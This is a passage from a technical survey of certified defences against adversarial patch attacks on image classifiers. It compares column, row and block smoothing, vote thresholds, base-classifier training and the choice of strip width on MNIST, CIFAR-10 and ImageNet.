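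Blocks have the higher clean accuracy in every row. Their certified accuracy is higher only in the first row, where they keep two and a half times as many pixels. In the last row it is 12 points lower, although the touched shares are nearly the same.

The pattern suggests that blocks give the right class a plurality more often but a large lead less often. A plausible reason is that a block can land in a corner and show only sky, while every full-height strip crosses the middle rows of the picture, where the object usually is. The right class can still win when a few blocks are uninformative, but its lead shrinks, and the check requires a nearly unanimous vote when the touched share is close to one half. This is an inference from the accuracy figures, and Levine and Feizi give no breakdown of the votes by position that could confirm it.

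Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, also trained row, column and block classifiers on CIFAR-10, using rows and columns 4 pixels wide and blocks 12 pixels on a side. Blocks had the highest clean accuracy in their tests too, but did not have a similar lead in certified accuracy.

On MNIST the difference between the shapes is much larger.

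| Kept part (MNIST, 5 × 5 patch) | Pixels kept | Touched share | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column, width 2 | 56 | 21.4% | 96.78% | 53.22% |
| Row, width 2 | 56 | 21.4% | 93.92% | 45.32% |
| Block, side 8 | 64 | 18.4% | 96.04% | 44.04% |

Columns beat blocks by 9 points, even though a block keeps more pixels and the patch touches fewer of the block ablations. Rows barely beat blocks and are 8 points worse than columns, a gap Levine and Feizi call slight. They tested rows only on MNIST.

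The results of Zhou and colleagues hint that rows work better than columns on photographs. Their summary lists a smoothing classifier with 86.6% clean accuracy for the 2 × 2 patch and one with 84.2% for the 5 × 5 patch. These must be different classifiers, because clean accuracy doesn't depend on patch size. The software used to choose them handles only rows and columns, and 84.2% is close to Levine and Feizi's figure for columns. The classifier with 86.6% accuracy therefore probably uses rows, and it was the better choice against the smaller patch.

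### Why columns might win

When a reviewer asked why columns do better, the researchers speculated that a column shows the base classifier more varied parts of the image than a block does. No experiment seems to have tested this directly. Such a test would compare shapes with the same number of pixels and the same share of positions touched by the patch, differing only in how far they spread.

Some evidence suggests that the base classifier is more accurate when the pixels it keeps are more spread out. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi found that it was substantially more accurate on a column than on a block with slightly more pixels. On CIFAR-10, keeping a one-pixel column of 32 pixels gives a clean accuracy of 72.58%, compared with less than 69% at every threshold for a 6 × 6 block of 36 pixels. Twenty-five random pixels, which are the most spread out, also did better than a 25-pixel block.

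But the advantage of spreading out disappears as ablations get larger. A column of width 8 and a block of side 16 both keep 256 pixels, but the block's clean accuracy is more than a percentage point higher. The conjecture also can't explain why columns beat rows on MNIST. In a square image, a row and a column of the same width keep the same number of pixels and have the same touched share. The columns' advantage must therefore come from the content of the images, for instance from how a digit's strokes are arranged from top to bottom.

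### Several blocks or columns at once

If varied views matter most, keeping two or three small pieces of the image from different places might help. Levine and Feizi tried this on MNIST. To limit the number of combinations, they divided the image into a fixed grid of non-overlapping blocks of side s, or columns of width s, and kept κ of them in each ablation.

For blocks, the grid has B = ⌈h/s⌉ × ⌈w/s⌉ cells, where the half brackets mean rounding up. A patch overlaps at most b = (⌈(m − 1)/s⌉ + 1)² of them. There are C(B, κ) possible ablations, and C(B − b, κ) of them avoid all the overlapped cells, so the patch touches at most

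Δ = C(B, κ) − C(B − b, κ).

The certificate uses this Δ as usual. The same formula applies to columns, with B = ⌈w/s⌉ and b = ⌈(m − 1)/s⌉ + 1.

This is the random-pixel count with grid cells in place of pixels. When s = 1, each cell is a pixel, B = hw and b = m², so the formula reduces to the one for random pixels. Multi-block smoothing is thus a compromise between a single block and random pixels, and the touched share rises with each added block, for the same reason as with random pixels.

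For MNIST with s = 4, the grid has 7 × 7 = 49 cells, and a 5 × 5 patch always overlaps 4 of them. If each ablation keeps two cells, there are C(49, 2) = 1,176 ablations. The patch avoids the kept cells in C(45, 2) = 990 of these and overlaps at least one in the other 186, or 15.8%.

| Kept part (MNIST, 5 × 5 patch) | Pixels kept | Number of ablations | Touched share | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
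|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 block, side 4 | 16 | 784 | 8.2% | 87.30% | 38.06% |
| 2 blocks, side 4 | 32 | 1,176 | 15.8% | 92.32% | 43.40% |
| 3 blocks, side 4 | 48 | 18,424 | 23.0% | 94.98% | 41.40% |
| 4 blocks, side 4 | 64 | 211,876 | 29.7% | 96.26% | 38.26% |
| 1 block, side 8 | 64 | 784 | 18.4% | 96.04% | 44.04% |
| 2 columns, width 1 | 56 | 378 | 33.1% | 96.50% | 39.18% |
| 3 columns, width 1 | 84 | 3,276 | 45.9% | 97.68% | 9.36% |
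| 2 columns, width 2 | 112 | 91 | 39.6% | 98.38% | 31.36% |
| 1 column, width 2 | 56 | 28 | 21.4% | 96.78% | 53.22% |

Adding a second block of side 4 raises certified accuracy from 38.06% to 43.40%, just below the 44.04% of the best single block. Four blocks of side 4 keep the same 64 pixels as one block of side 8 and reach nearly the same clean accuracy, but their certified accuracy is 6 points lower because the patch touches 30% of the ablations instead of 18%. They also require more than 200,000 runs of the network per image.

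The idea fails badly for columns. Two separate one-pixel columns keep as many pixels as one column of width 2 and classify unattacked digits about equally well, but their certified accuracy is 14 points lower. A patch already spans 5 of the 28 columns, so each additional column is likely to hit it. Only the three multi-column settings in the table keep the touched share below one half, so no other multi-column setting can certify anything against a 5 × 5 patch on MNIST.

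These results count against a simple version of the conjecture. Spreading the retained pixels across the image gained almost nothing in clean accuracy at an equal pixel count, and the larger share of ablations touched by a patch outweighed the benefit of the extra variety. A single column does better because it is one connected piece that spans the full height of the image.

### Blocks on ImageNet

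Levine and Feizi tested only columns on ImageNet. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, later tested blocks too. Their base classifiers were vision transformers, which cut an image into small tiles and relate the tiles to one another, so the network can skip blank ones. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 blocks of any given size, so most of their tests used only a regularly spaced subset.

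They tried blocks with sides of 55 to 115 pixels, spaced 7, 10 or 14 pixels apart. Even the best combination certified up to 5 percentage points fewer images than columns on ViT-B, the largest of their transformers. Columns 25 pixels wide certified 38.8% of images against 32 × 32 patches on that network. To check whether the spacing explained the gap, they ran all 50,176 blocks of side 75, one of the best-performing sizes, and found no improvement over columns.

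On ImageNet, a 32 × 32 patch touches 22.4% of the blocks of side 75 and 22.3% of the columns 19 pixels wide. The block keeps more pixels than the column (5,625 against 4,256), but, as on CIFAR-10, it has lower certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues concluded that blocks needed further investigation to match columns, and no later comparison of the two on ImageNet seems to have changed that.

A method close to block smoothing matched column smoothing when the column classifier used a convolutional network. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) presents BagCert, a network in which each vote depends on only a small square of the image. With squares 17 pixels wide and the same 2Δ test, BagCert certified 18.9% of ImageNet images against 32 × 32 patches. Salman and colleagues measured 18.3% for a column-smoothed ResNet-50 at width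 19 and 19.5% at width 25, though training that network on wider columns raised the result to about 27%. Network and training thus affect results on ImageNet more than shape does.

*MRCert* (2026) still lists a serious loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet as a drawback of smoothing in general. Columns have narrowed that loss, but ViT-B reaches 73.2% with columns of width 37, compared with 81.8% without a defence.

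### Wide, flat patches

All these comparisons assume a square patch, and the ranking changes if the attacker can choose another shape. A patch a pixels wide and b pixels tall touches a + s − 1 columns, b + s − 1 rows and (a + s − 1)(b + s − 1) blocks. Each factor is capped at the side length of the image. The next table gives the shares of columns, rows and blocks touched on CIFAR-10 by patches of about the same area.

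| Patch, width × height | Columns of width 4 | Rows of width 4 | Blocks of side 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 12 × 2 | 46.9% | 15.6% | 29.2% |
| 24 × 1 | 84.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 × 24 | 12.5% | 84.4% | 37.5% |

Column smoothing can certify an image against a patch 12 pixels wide and 2 tall only if the columns agree almost unanimously, and it cannot certify any image against a patch 24 pixels wide. Metzen and Yatsura found that its certified accuracy fell close to 0% on both. They saw no reason why an attacker would use only square patches, so they did not treat column smoothing as a general patch defence and compared BagCert with block smoothing instead.

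The objection holds if the attacker can use any patch of a given area. It is weaker when the defender knows that the patch is a compact sticker, because the sticker can be no wider than a square that contains it. Blocks are safer when the defender doesn't know the shape, since each of the four patches in the table touches less than half of them.

Classifiers that keep different shapes can also be combined. Zhou and colleagues take a majority vote among a row, a column and a block classifier, and certify the result whenever two of the three are certified for the same label. With a finer, position-aware check added, this gave 88.1% clean and 57.8% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches, compared with 84.2% and 57.1% for their baseline smoothing classifier. They tested only square patches, but by the counts in the table, the row and block classifiers could still certify an image against a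 24 × 1 patch that defeats the column classifier. The combination takes 1,088 network runs per CIFAR-10 image.

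## Training the base classifier and setting the vote threshold

The base classifier has to label images with most of their pixels missing, whatever shape the defender keeps. The margin theorem holds for any deterministic network, so neither the training nor the voting rule can make a certificate false, but both affect how many images receive one. On MNIST, a different voting rule at the same strip width raised certified accuracy from 19% to 53%.

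### Encoding the missing pixels

An ablation has the same size as the original image, with the retained strip in its original place, so the hidden pixels need some value. Filling them with black would be ambiguous because black is also a real colour. MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background, so the network could not distinguish background from missing pixels, or locate a strip of empty background in the image.

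Levine and Feizi reused the encoding from their earlier work on scattered pixels. A grey pixel of brightness v, between 0 and 1, becomes the pair (v, 1 − v), and a hidden pixel becomes (0, 0). The two values of a visible pixel always add up to 1, so even a black pixel, (0, 1), can't be confused with a hidden one. Colour images get six channels: red, green and blue, followed by 1 minus each of them. A hidden pixel in a colour image is six zeros.

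In the earlier paper, Levine and Feizi also wanted the hidden value to be equally far from every colour, so that the network would not treat it as more like one colour than another. It is equally far if distance means the sum of the absolute differences across channels, which is 1 for every shade in greyscale images and 3 for every colour in colour images. In straight-line distance, the hidden value in greyscale images is closer to mid-grey (0.71) than to black or white (1).

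Salman and colleagues found the extra channels unnecessary, replicating the earlier results with hidden pixels set to 0 in the usual three channels. They tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where a strip is rarely plain black, so the finding may not carry over to MNIST. With three channels, a defender can start from a standard network already trained on whole photographs without changing its first layer. The certificate holds with either encoding because it requires only that an ablation contain nothing from outside the retained strip.

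### Training on one strip at a time

For each batch of training images, Levine and Feizi pick one strip position at random, blank out everything outside that strip in every image, and train the network to give the right label. The images in a batch share a position only to save time. Training involves no patches or simulated attacks, and each image needs one run of the network per pass through the data, as in ordinary training.

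| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Passes through the training set | 400 | 350 | 60 |
| Images per batch | 128 | 128 | 196 |
| Learning rate, cut tenfold at each step | 0.01, 0.001 | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 |
| Random changes to training images | none | shifts and mirroring | mirroring |

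Training on MNIST took about 1 hour on one GPU, less than half the time needed for CIFAR-10. With 50,000 training images, the CIFAR-10 run has about 137,000 batches, so each of the 32 strip positions is used in roughly 4,300 batches. In block smoothing, each of the 1,024 positions is used in only about 130.

Salman and colleagues start from networks trained on whole ImageNet photographs and train them for 30 more passes on strips. They consider pretraining especially necessary for transformers on CIFAR-10, because transformers need a lot of data to learn from scratch. They blank out the hidden columns of each CIFAR-10 image before enlarging it to 224 × 224 pixels to fit the pretrained networks, so the certificate still refers to the original 32 × 32 image. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022) trains its transformer on strips in several stages, using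 the class labels and a tokenizer, which is a model that turns an image into a list of codes.

Salman and colleagues found that ResNets overfit severely to ablations, with accuracy on new images dropping substantially as training continued. They report that using a copy of the ResNet-50 saved earlier in training raised its certified accuracy by nearly 10%. Their table shows a smaller gain against 32 × 32 patches, from 14.0% for Levine and Feizi's classifier to 19.5% for theirs at the same strip width, and some of that gain may come from starting with a pretrained network. Either way, the first ImageNet result for column smoothing understated what the method could do with the same network.

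### One network for each width

Levine and Feizi trained a separate network for every retained width, because a network trained only on strips 4 pixels wide has not learned to classify strips 11 pixels wide. Their earlier work had likewise kept the same number of pixels in training and in use. For CIFAR-10 they trained 11 networks for columns and 18 for blocks, which took about 2.5 hours each, or roughly 70 hours in total. One NeurIPS reviewer saw the need for separate networks as a drawback, because accuracy falls sharply if the width is a little too large. After the reply, the reviewer accepted that the width plays the same role as the noise level in Gaussian smoothing and seemed a reasonable trade-off.

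Salman and colleagues avoided retraining for each column width on ImageNet by training each network on columns 19 pixels wide and certifying it with columns of 19, 25 and 37 pixels. How well this works depends on the network. A ResNet-50 trained at width 19 and used at width 37 certified 19.0% of images against 32 × 32 patches, compared with about 27% when it was also trained at width 37. For ViT-S, a smaller relative of ViT-B, no training width improved certified accuracy by more than 1.3 points over width 19, so one training run is nearly enough. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of a network they trained at width 5 dropped steeply when they used it on wider columns.

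Neither the patch size nor the vote threshold plays any part in training, so changing them never requires a new network.

### Top-1 voting and thresholded voting

The simplest rule is top-1 voting, in which every ablation votes for its highest-scoring class. Levine and Feizi prefer the threshold θ, which they compare with the softmax scores, the network's raw outputs (logits) rescaled to be positive and add up to 1. The main text of their paper applies θ to the logits, but a formula in the appendix applies it to the softmax scores, and the values they tested, from 0.1 to 0.4, fit only the softmax version well.

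Because the scores add up to 1, θ limits how many classes one ablation can vote for. The limit is four classes at θ = 0.2, three at 0.3 and two at 0.4. At 0.5 or above, an ablation votes for one class or none. The table shows the votes of four invented strips from a picture of the digit 4.

| Highest scores on the strip | Top-1 | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" 0.85, "9" 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
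| "4" 0.45, "9" 0.35 | 4 | 4 and 9 | 4 and 9 | 4 |
| "9" 0.35, "4" 0.32 | 9 | 4 and 9 | 4 and 9 | none |
| "1" 0.15, all others lower | 1 | none | none | none |

A strip that votes for both "4" and "9", or for neither, doesn't change the lead of "4" over "9". Thresholding therefore helps on the third strip, where top-1 voting narrowly picks the wrong digit. It hurts on the second strip at θ = 0.2 and 0.3, where top-1 voting would have added a vote to the lead.

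The 2Δ bound still holds under the new voting rule, because an ablation that the patch touches can at most remove one vote from class c and add one to any given rival. An attacker may get a single ablation to vote for several rivals at once, but each rival gains at most one vote from it, and the theorem compares c with each rival separately.

### What the threshold changes

Levine and Feizi tried three thresholds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy on validation images against 5 × 5 patches for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 42 × 42 patches for ImageNet.

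| Kept part | Top-1 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, column of width 2 | 19.22% | not tested | 51.46% | 53.22% | 52.34% |
| MNIST, column of width 4 | 19.86% | not tested | 38.92% | 32.98% | 32.52% |
| MNIST, block of side 4 | 10.80% | not tested | 38.06% | 29.62% | 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10, column of width 4 | 57.36% | not tested | 56.62% | 58.08% | 57.12% |
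| CIFAR-10, block of side 12 | 56.08% | not tested | 53.26% | 55.66% | 54.34% |
| ImageNet, column of width 25 | not tested | 12.0% | 14.5% | 13.8% | 12.3% |

The threshold greatly improves the results on MNIST but hardly affects those on CIFAR-10. At width 2 on MNIST, it also raises clean accuracy from 72.80% to 96.78%. Levine and Feizi attribute the improvement to blank strips of black background, which must vote for some digit under top-1 voting. A strip of a CIFAR-10 photograph, by contrast, always holds some information.

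In a hypothetical image of a 4, the strokes span 14 of the 28 columns. Strips of width 2 overlap the digit at 15 positions, and the other 13 strips are blank. The network labels 14 of the 15 strips on the digit "4" and one "9", and it labels blank strips "1" by default.

| Rule | Votes for "4" | Votes for "1" | Votes for "9" | Abstentions | Smallest lead | Lead needed | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
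| Top-1 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 13 | no |
| θ = 0.3 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 12 | yes |

A 5 × 5 patch touches 6 strips, so the correct digit must lead by at least 12 votes, or 13 against a digit that wins ties, as "1" does against "4". Under top-1 voting, "4" wins by only one vote, so an attacker can overturn the result by changing a single strip. When the blank strips abstain, "4" still leads by 8 votes to 7 after the worst attack.

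Abstaining has a cost, because an image needs enough informative strips to build up the required lead. If every blank strip abstains, a digit d columns wide can collect at most d + s − 1 votes, one from each strip that overlaps it. The lead must be at least 2(m + s − 1), so a certificate requires

d ≥ 2m + s − 1.

To be certified against 5 × 5 patches, a digit must span at least 11 columns with strips of width 2, or 18 with strips of width 9. A thin handwritten 1 is too narrow in both cases, so it can be certified only if the network learns to recognise a 1 from the empty columns beside it.

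On CIFAR-10 the gain at the best column width is 0.72 points, or 36 of 5,000 images. Top-1 voting was better than all three thresholds at every block size except side 4. Levine and Feizi describe the column certificates as not very sensitive to θ. That is fair for the best width on each dataset but not in general, since certified accuracy for MNIST blocks of side 4 halves between θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.4.

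Levine and Feizi allowed several votes per ablation to help with many classes, where the right class may often be among the top few without being first. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, certified accuracy peaks at θ = 0.2. A peak is expected, because a low threshold gives votes to too many rivals and a high one withholds votes from the right class. However, the validation set had only 1,000 images, so the gap between 14.5% and 13.8% is 7 images. Levine and Feizi ran no top-1 comparison on ImageNet and tested no threshold of 0.5 or more on any dataset. Such a threshold would have allowed abstention but not multiple votes, so their results don't separate the effects of the two.

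### Choosing θ on validation images

The defender can compare thresholds without rerunning the network by classifying all ablations of the validation images once and storing the softmax scores. For each candidate θ, and for top-1 voting as a baseline, the defender counts the votes, applies the margin test for the required patch size and computes the certified accuracy. The defender then picks the candidate with the highest certified accuracy and can use clean accuracy to decide between close candidates. On ImageNet, for example, clean accuracy falls steadily from 44.0% at θ = 0.1 to 40.9% at θ = 0.4.

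The final certified accuracy must be measured on images that were not used to choose the threshold. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used 5,000 images for validation and another 5,000 for testing. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 for each. Certified accuracy was slightly lower on the test images than on the validation images for all three datasets: 52.44% versus 53.22% on MNIST, 57.58% versus 58.08% on CIFAR-10, and 13.9% versus 14.5% on ImageNet.

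The threshold θ must also be the same for every image. If θ depended on the image, for instance on the average score of its strips, a patch could change the votes of strips it doesn't touch, and the proof would fail.

### How a failed classifier shows

On MNIST, blocks of side 1, 2 and 3 gave 9.76% clean accuracy and no certified images at all three thresholds. With top-1 voting, their clean and certified accuracy were both 10.80%. A network that had learned only how common each digit is would produce both sets of results.

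Such a network gives each digit a score of about 0.1. No score reaches the lowest threshold of 0.2, so every block abstains and all ten classes tie at zero votes. The tie rule returns the class with the smallest index, presumably the digit 0, which is right for about a tenth of the images. Under top-1 voting, each block must vote, and all 784 vote for the same digit. The vote is unanimous, so every image gets a certificate, but only the tenth or so that show that digit are classified correctly. A certified accuracy equal to the clean accuracy, with both near chance, is therefore a sign that the classifier always gives the same answer.

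This probably also explains why top-1 voting certifies more MNIST images than any threshold does for columns of width 7 to 9. At width 9, it certifies 17.28% of images, compared with at most 8.32% with a threshold. Images of the default digit get the votes of all their blank strips under top-1 voting, but with a threshold those strips abstain and the lead is too small to certify the image.

Low accuracy at a small block size may come from a failed training run as well as from blocks that are too small to classify. On MNIST, clean accuracy at θ = 0.2 jumped from 9.76% for blocks of side 3 to 87.30% for side 4, which suggests that training at side 3 got stuck predicting the same class for every input. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy at the same threshold was 41.88% for side 3, 27.88% for side 4 and 58.64% for side 5. The dip at side 4 looks more like a bad training run than an effect of block size,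 so it is worth retraining before ruling the size out.

### The voting rule in later work

A NeurIPS reviewer complained that Levine and Feizi had hidden the threshold θ under "Implementation Details" although it played a crucial role. It is still there in the published version, and later papers differ on whether to use it. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* includes the threshold in its description of column smoothing. Salman and colleagues instead count only the top-1 label of each ablation. They require a lead strictly greater than 2Δ, which is one vote more than necessary when the winner also wins ties. Since they worked with photographs, the simpler rule probably made little difference to their results.

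*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* defines the votes of all such defences as top-1 labels. Its own method, CostCert, proves that the right label stays among the k labels with the most votes, for a k that the user chooses. The proof assumes that each ablation casts exactly one vote, so an attacker who controls Δ ablations has Δ votes to distribute among all the rival labels. With a threshold of 0.3, one ablation can vote for three classes, and the attacker could have up to 3Δ votes. A defender using CostCert must therefore either vote by top-1 label or account for the larger number of votes.

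## Choosing the width for the patch size to be withstood

On photographs, the retained width s affects certified accuracy far more than the vote threshold θ does. With column smoothing on CIFAR-10, θ made little difference at the best width, but certified accuracy at θ = 0.3 ranged from 45% to 58% across the widths that Levine and Feizi tried.

A wider strip gives the base classifier more of the picture, so it labels more strips correctly and the right class gains votes. But the patch also touches one more strip for every pixel of added width, so the required lead of 2Δ rises by two votes per pixel.

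On any one image, an extra pixel of width therefore helps only if it increases the right class's lead by at least two votes. This happens if one strip switches from the strongest rival to the right class, or if two strips that used to abstain now vote for the right class.

For blocks, the required lead is 2(m + s − 1)² votes, so increasing the block side from s to s + 1 raises it by 4(m + s) − 2. Against a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10, the increase is 38 of the 1,024 votes (3.7%) when s = 5 and 66 votes (6.4%) when s = 12. For columns, each extra pixel of width raises the required lead by 2 of the 32 votes (6.25%), whatever the current width.

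### The largest patch a vote can withstand

Let L again be the winner's lead over its strongest rival, less 1 if the rival wins ties. The largest patch that a column vote withstands is then m = ⌊L/2⌋ − s + 1, as before. For blocks, the condition is (m + s − 1)² ≤ L/2, which gives

m = ⌊√(L/2)⌋ − s + 1.

If the result is zero or less, the image has no certificate for any patch. For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier using blocks of side 12 gives the right class 700 votes and the strongest rival 150, and the rival wins ties. Then L = 549, and √(L/2) is about 16.6, which rounds down to 16, so m = 16 − 12 + 1 = 5.

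The image in the earlier worked example had 25 votes for "ship", 5 for "airplane" and 2 abstentions. The next table applies the same votes to column strips of width 4 and width 8, with a 5 × 5 patch and ties going to "airplane".

| Width | Δ | Votes "ship" needs | Votes it has | Worst case after the attack | Certificate | Largest patch withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 22 | 25 | 17 to 13 | yes | 6 × 6 |
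| 8 | 12 | 30 | 25 | 13 to 17 | no | 2 × 2 |

A real classifier would cast different votes at the two widths. With strips twice as wide, it might give "ship" 28 votes and "airplane" 3, which is just enough for a certificate at width 8. To make up for the four extra pixels of width, the right class must gain three votes and the rival must lose two.

### The ceiling under a unanimous vote

The formulas also give the largest patch that a classifier could certify. On CIFAR-10 the best possible column vote is 32 to 0. The first class wins every tie, so it has L = 32 and can withstand patches up to 17 − s pixels wide. For every other class, some class with a smaller index has zero votes, so L = 31 and the limit is 16 − s. At s = 4 the limits are 13 pixels for the first class and 12 for the other nine.

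For any image with an even width w, the limit for all classes but the first is

m + s ≤ w/2.

The patch and the column together can span at most half the image's width. In an ImageNet photograph 224 pixels wide, the patch can therefore be up to 93 pixels wide with columns of width 19, 87 with width 25 and 75 with width 37.

Blocks have a slightly higher limit. A unanimous vote on CIFAR-10 gives L = 1,024 or 1,023, depending on the tie rule, and ⌊√(L/2)⌋ = 22 either way. The patch side can therefore be at most 23 − s, which is 11 pixels for blocks of side 12. For 5 × 5 patches, the block side can be at most 18, as given earlier. At side 18 the patch touches 22² = 484 blocks, so the required lead is 968 votes. At side 19 it touches 529, and the required lead of 1,058 is more than the total number of votes.

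Certified accuracy drops quickly as the block side nears its limit. With top-1 voting, Levine and Feizi's block classifiers certified 50.12% of CIFAR-10 validation images at side 16, 45.14% at side 17 and 33.98% at side 18. Clean accuracy stayed near 92% or 93%, but the lead required for a certificate rose from 78% to 86% to 95% of all votes.

Experiments on ImageNet reach the column limit. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* tested a ViT-B with columns of width 19 on patches from 16 to 112 pixels wide, in steps of 16. On 2,365 of the 50,000 validation images, all 224 strips voted for the right class. A 96-pixel patch touches 114 strips, so the required lead is 228 votes, more than the 224 available. Even the unanimous images therefore failed every test that compares the winner with each rival separately, though the paper's own method still proved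 that the right label stays among the top two. By the formula, the unanimous images would pass at 93 pixels. Under the paper's strict rule, no other images would, so certified accuracy just below the limit would be 4.7%.

### Accuracy against width

The table below gives Levine and Feizi's results for columns at θ = 0.3, with 5 × 5 patches and 5,000 validation images for each dataset. The required lead is out of 32 votes for CIFAR-10 and 28 for MNIST, and it is one vote higher when ties go to the rival.

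| Width s | Required lead | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | MNIST clean | MNIST certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 72.58% | 50.94% | 93.22% | 47.82% |
| 2 | 12 | 77.70% | 54.14% | 96.78% | 53.22% |
| 3 | 14 | 81.74% | 56.76% | 97.70% | 47.22% |
| 4 | 16 | 84.04% | 58.08% | 97.92% | 32.98% |
| 5 | 18 | 85.66% | 56.08% | 98.26% | 25.72% |
| 6 | 20 | 87.90% | 56.26% | 98.30% | 21.52% |
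| 7 | 22 | 89.48% | 54.36% | 98.60% | 15.94% |
| 8 | 24 | 90.68% | 52.90% | 98.68% | 11.52% |
| 9 | 26 | 91.30% | 49.96% | 98.82% | 8.16% |
| 10 | 28 | 91.74% | 49.00% | | |
| 11 | 30 | 92.26% | 45.12% | | |

Clean accuracy rises with every pixel of width on both datasets. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises up to width 4 and then falls. The share of correctly labelled images that are also certified is 70% at width 1 and 69% at width 4, although the required lead grows from 10 votes to 16. Up to this width the leads grow almost as fast as the requirement, so certified accuracy rises with clean accuracy. Beyond width 4 the leads grow too little to match the requirement, partly because no lead can exceed 32 votes, and the share drops to 58% at width 8 and 49% at width 11.

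With columns 11 pixels wide, an image of any class but the first needs at least 31 of the 32 votes to be certified. Nearly half of the validation images are still certified, which shows that a third of a CIFAR-10 photograph is often enough for the classifier to identify its subject.

Certified accuracy stays within two points of its maximum from width 3 to width 6, while clean accuracy rises by six points. Blocks show a similar pattern with top-1 voting: from side 10 to side 14, certified accuracy stays between 54.6% and 56.1%, while clean accuracy rises from 82.00% to 89.86%. Small irregularities, such as width 6 coming out slightly ahead of width 5, are probably noise, because Levine and Feizi trained a new network for each width and the difference is only 9 images. The peak at width 4 seems reliable, since Salman and colleagues tested a separately trained network at several widths on CIFAR-10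 and also found 4 to be the best.

On MNIST, certified accuracy peaks at width 2 and then falls much more steeply. A network can recognise most digits from strips 2 pixels wide, so wider strips add little clean accuracy. From width 2 to width 9, clean accuracy rises by 2 points and certified accuracy falls by 45. Blank strips make the fall worse, because when they abstain, each extra pixel of strip width adds one column to the minimum width a digit needs to be certified.

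On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues found that widening the strip reduces certified accuracy very little. Part of the contrast they draw with the steep trade-off on CIFAR-10 is a matter of scale. The widths in their ImageNet tables, 19 to 37 pixels out of 224, correspond to about 2.7 to 5.3 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image, a range where the CIFAR-10 curve is also nearly flat. An extra pixel adds two votes out of 224 to the required lead on ImageNet, compared with two out of 32 on CIFAR-10.

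The best width also depends on the network. When Salman and colleagues trained and certified networks at widths from 1 to 67 pixels, the ResNet-50 did best at width 37, while the ViT-S gained little beyond width 19.

### Accuracy against patch size

The formula gives each image's largest certifiable patch from the votes of all its strips. Certified accuracy at patch side m is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose largest certifiable patch is at least m. One run over the validation images therefore gives certified accuracy at every patch size for that strip width, and it declines gradually as the patch grows. PatchGuard, the masking defence by Xiang and colleagues, sizes its masks for one patch size and gives no certificate against larger patches.

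Xiang and colleagues tested column smoothing with width 4 on CIFAR-10 and measured 68.9% certified accuracy against 2 × 2 patches and 56.2% against 5 × 5, a loss of about 4 points per extra pixel of patch width. They also tested width 25 on larger photographs, including ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Images (column width 25) | Clean | Patch of 1% of pixels | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
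| ImageNette | 92.1% | 82.3% | 79.1% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |

In both rows, certified accuracy falls by between 6 and 7 points from the smallest patch to the largest. That is 8% of the certified images on ImageNette and 37% on ImageNet. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so predictions from different strips differ more often, and a larger share of the certified images have only just enough votes to be certified.

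Each extra pixel of patch or strip width raises the required lead by two votes, so their effects on certified accuracy can be compared. On CIFAR-10, widening the strips from 4 to 8 pixels raises the required lead from 16 to 24 votes and lowers certified accuracy by 5 points. Keeping the strips at 4 pixels and enlarging the patch from 5 to 9 pixels raises the required lead by the same amount, and would lower certified accuracy by about 17 points if the loss of 4 points per pixel continued. By this estimate, the wider strips recover roughly two thirds of that loss through better votes.

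### Whether the best width depends on the patch size

Levine and Feizi plotted certified accuracy against column width for several patch sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with θ = 0.3. They concluded that the best width "seems not to depend on the patch size". On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was still high for 9 × 9 patches. If they are right, a defender can train one network and use it against many patch sizes.

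The claim can't hold for every patch size. As the patch shrinks to nothing, certified accuracy becomes clean accuracy, which is highest for the widest strips. Against a 13 × 13 patch on CIFAR-10, however, no strip wider than 3 pixels can certify any class but the first. So the best width must fall as the patch grows, and the useful question is how quickly it falls at the patch sizes that matter.

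The best width should fall slowly as the patch grows. Each extra pixel of patch adds two votes to the required lead at every width, so the images that lose their certificates are those with at most one vote to spare. If there are about as many of these at width 4 as at width 6, certified accuracy drops by about the same amount at both widths and the best width does not change.

Salman and colleagues' ImageNet results provide a check. They certified their networks trained at width 19 at widths 19, 25 and 37 against patches of 23, 32 and 39 pixels, which cover 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. The table shows three of their six networks, including ViT-T, the smallest transformer.

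| Network | Width | Clean | 23 pixels | 32 pixels | 39 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| ViT-B | 25 | 71.1% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 19.5% | 16.4% |
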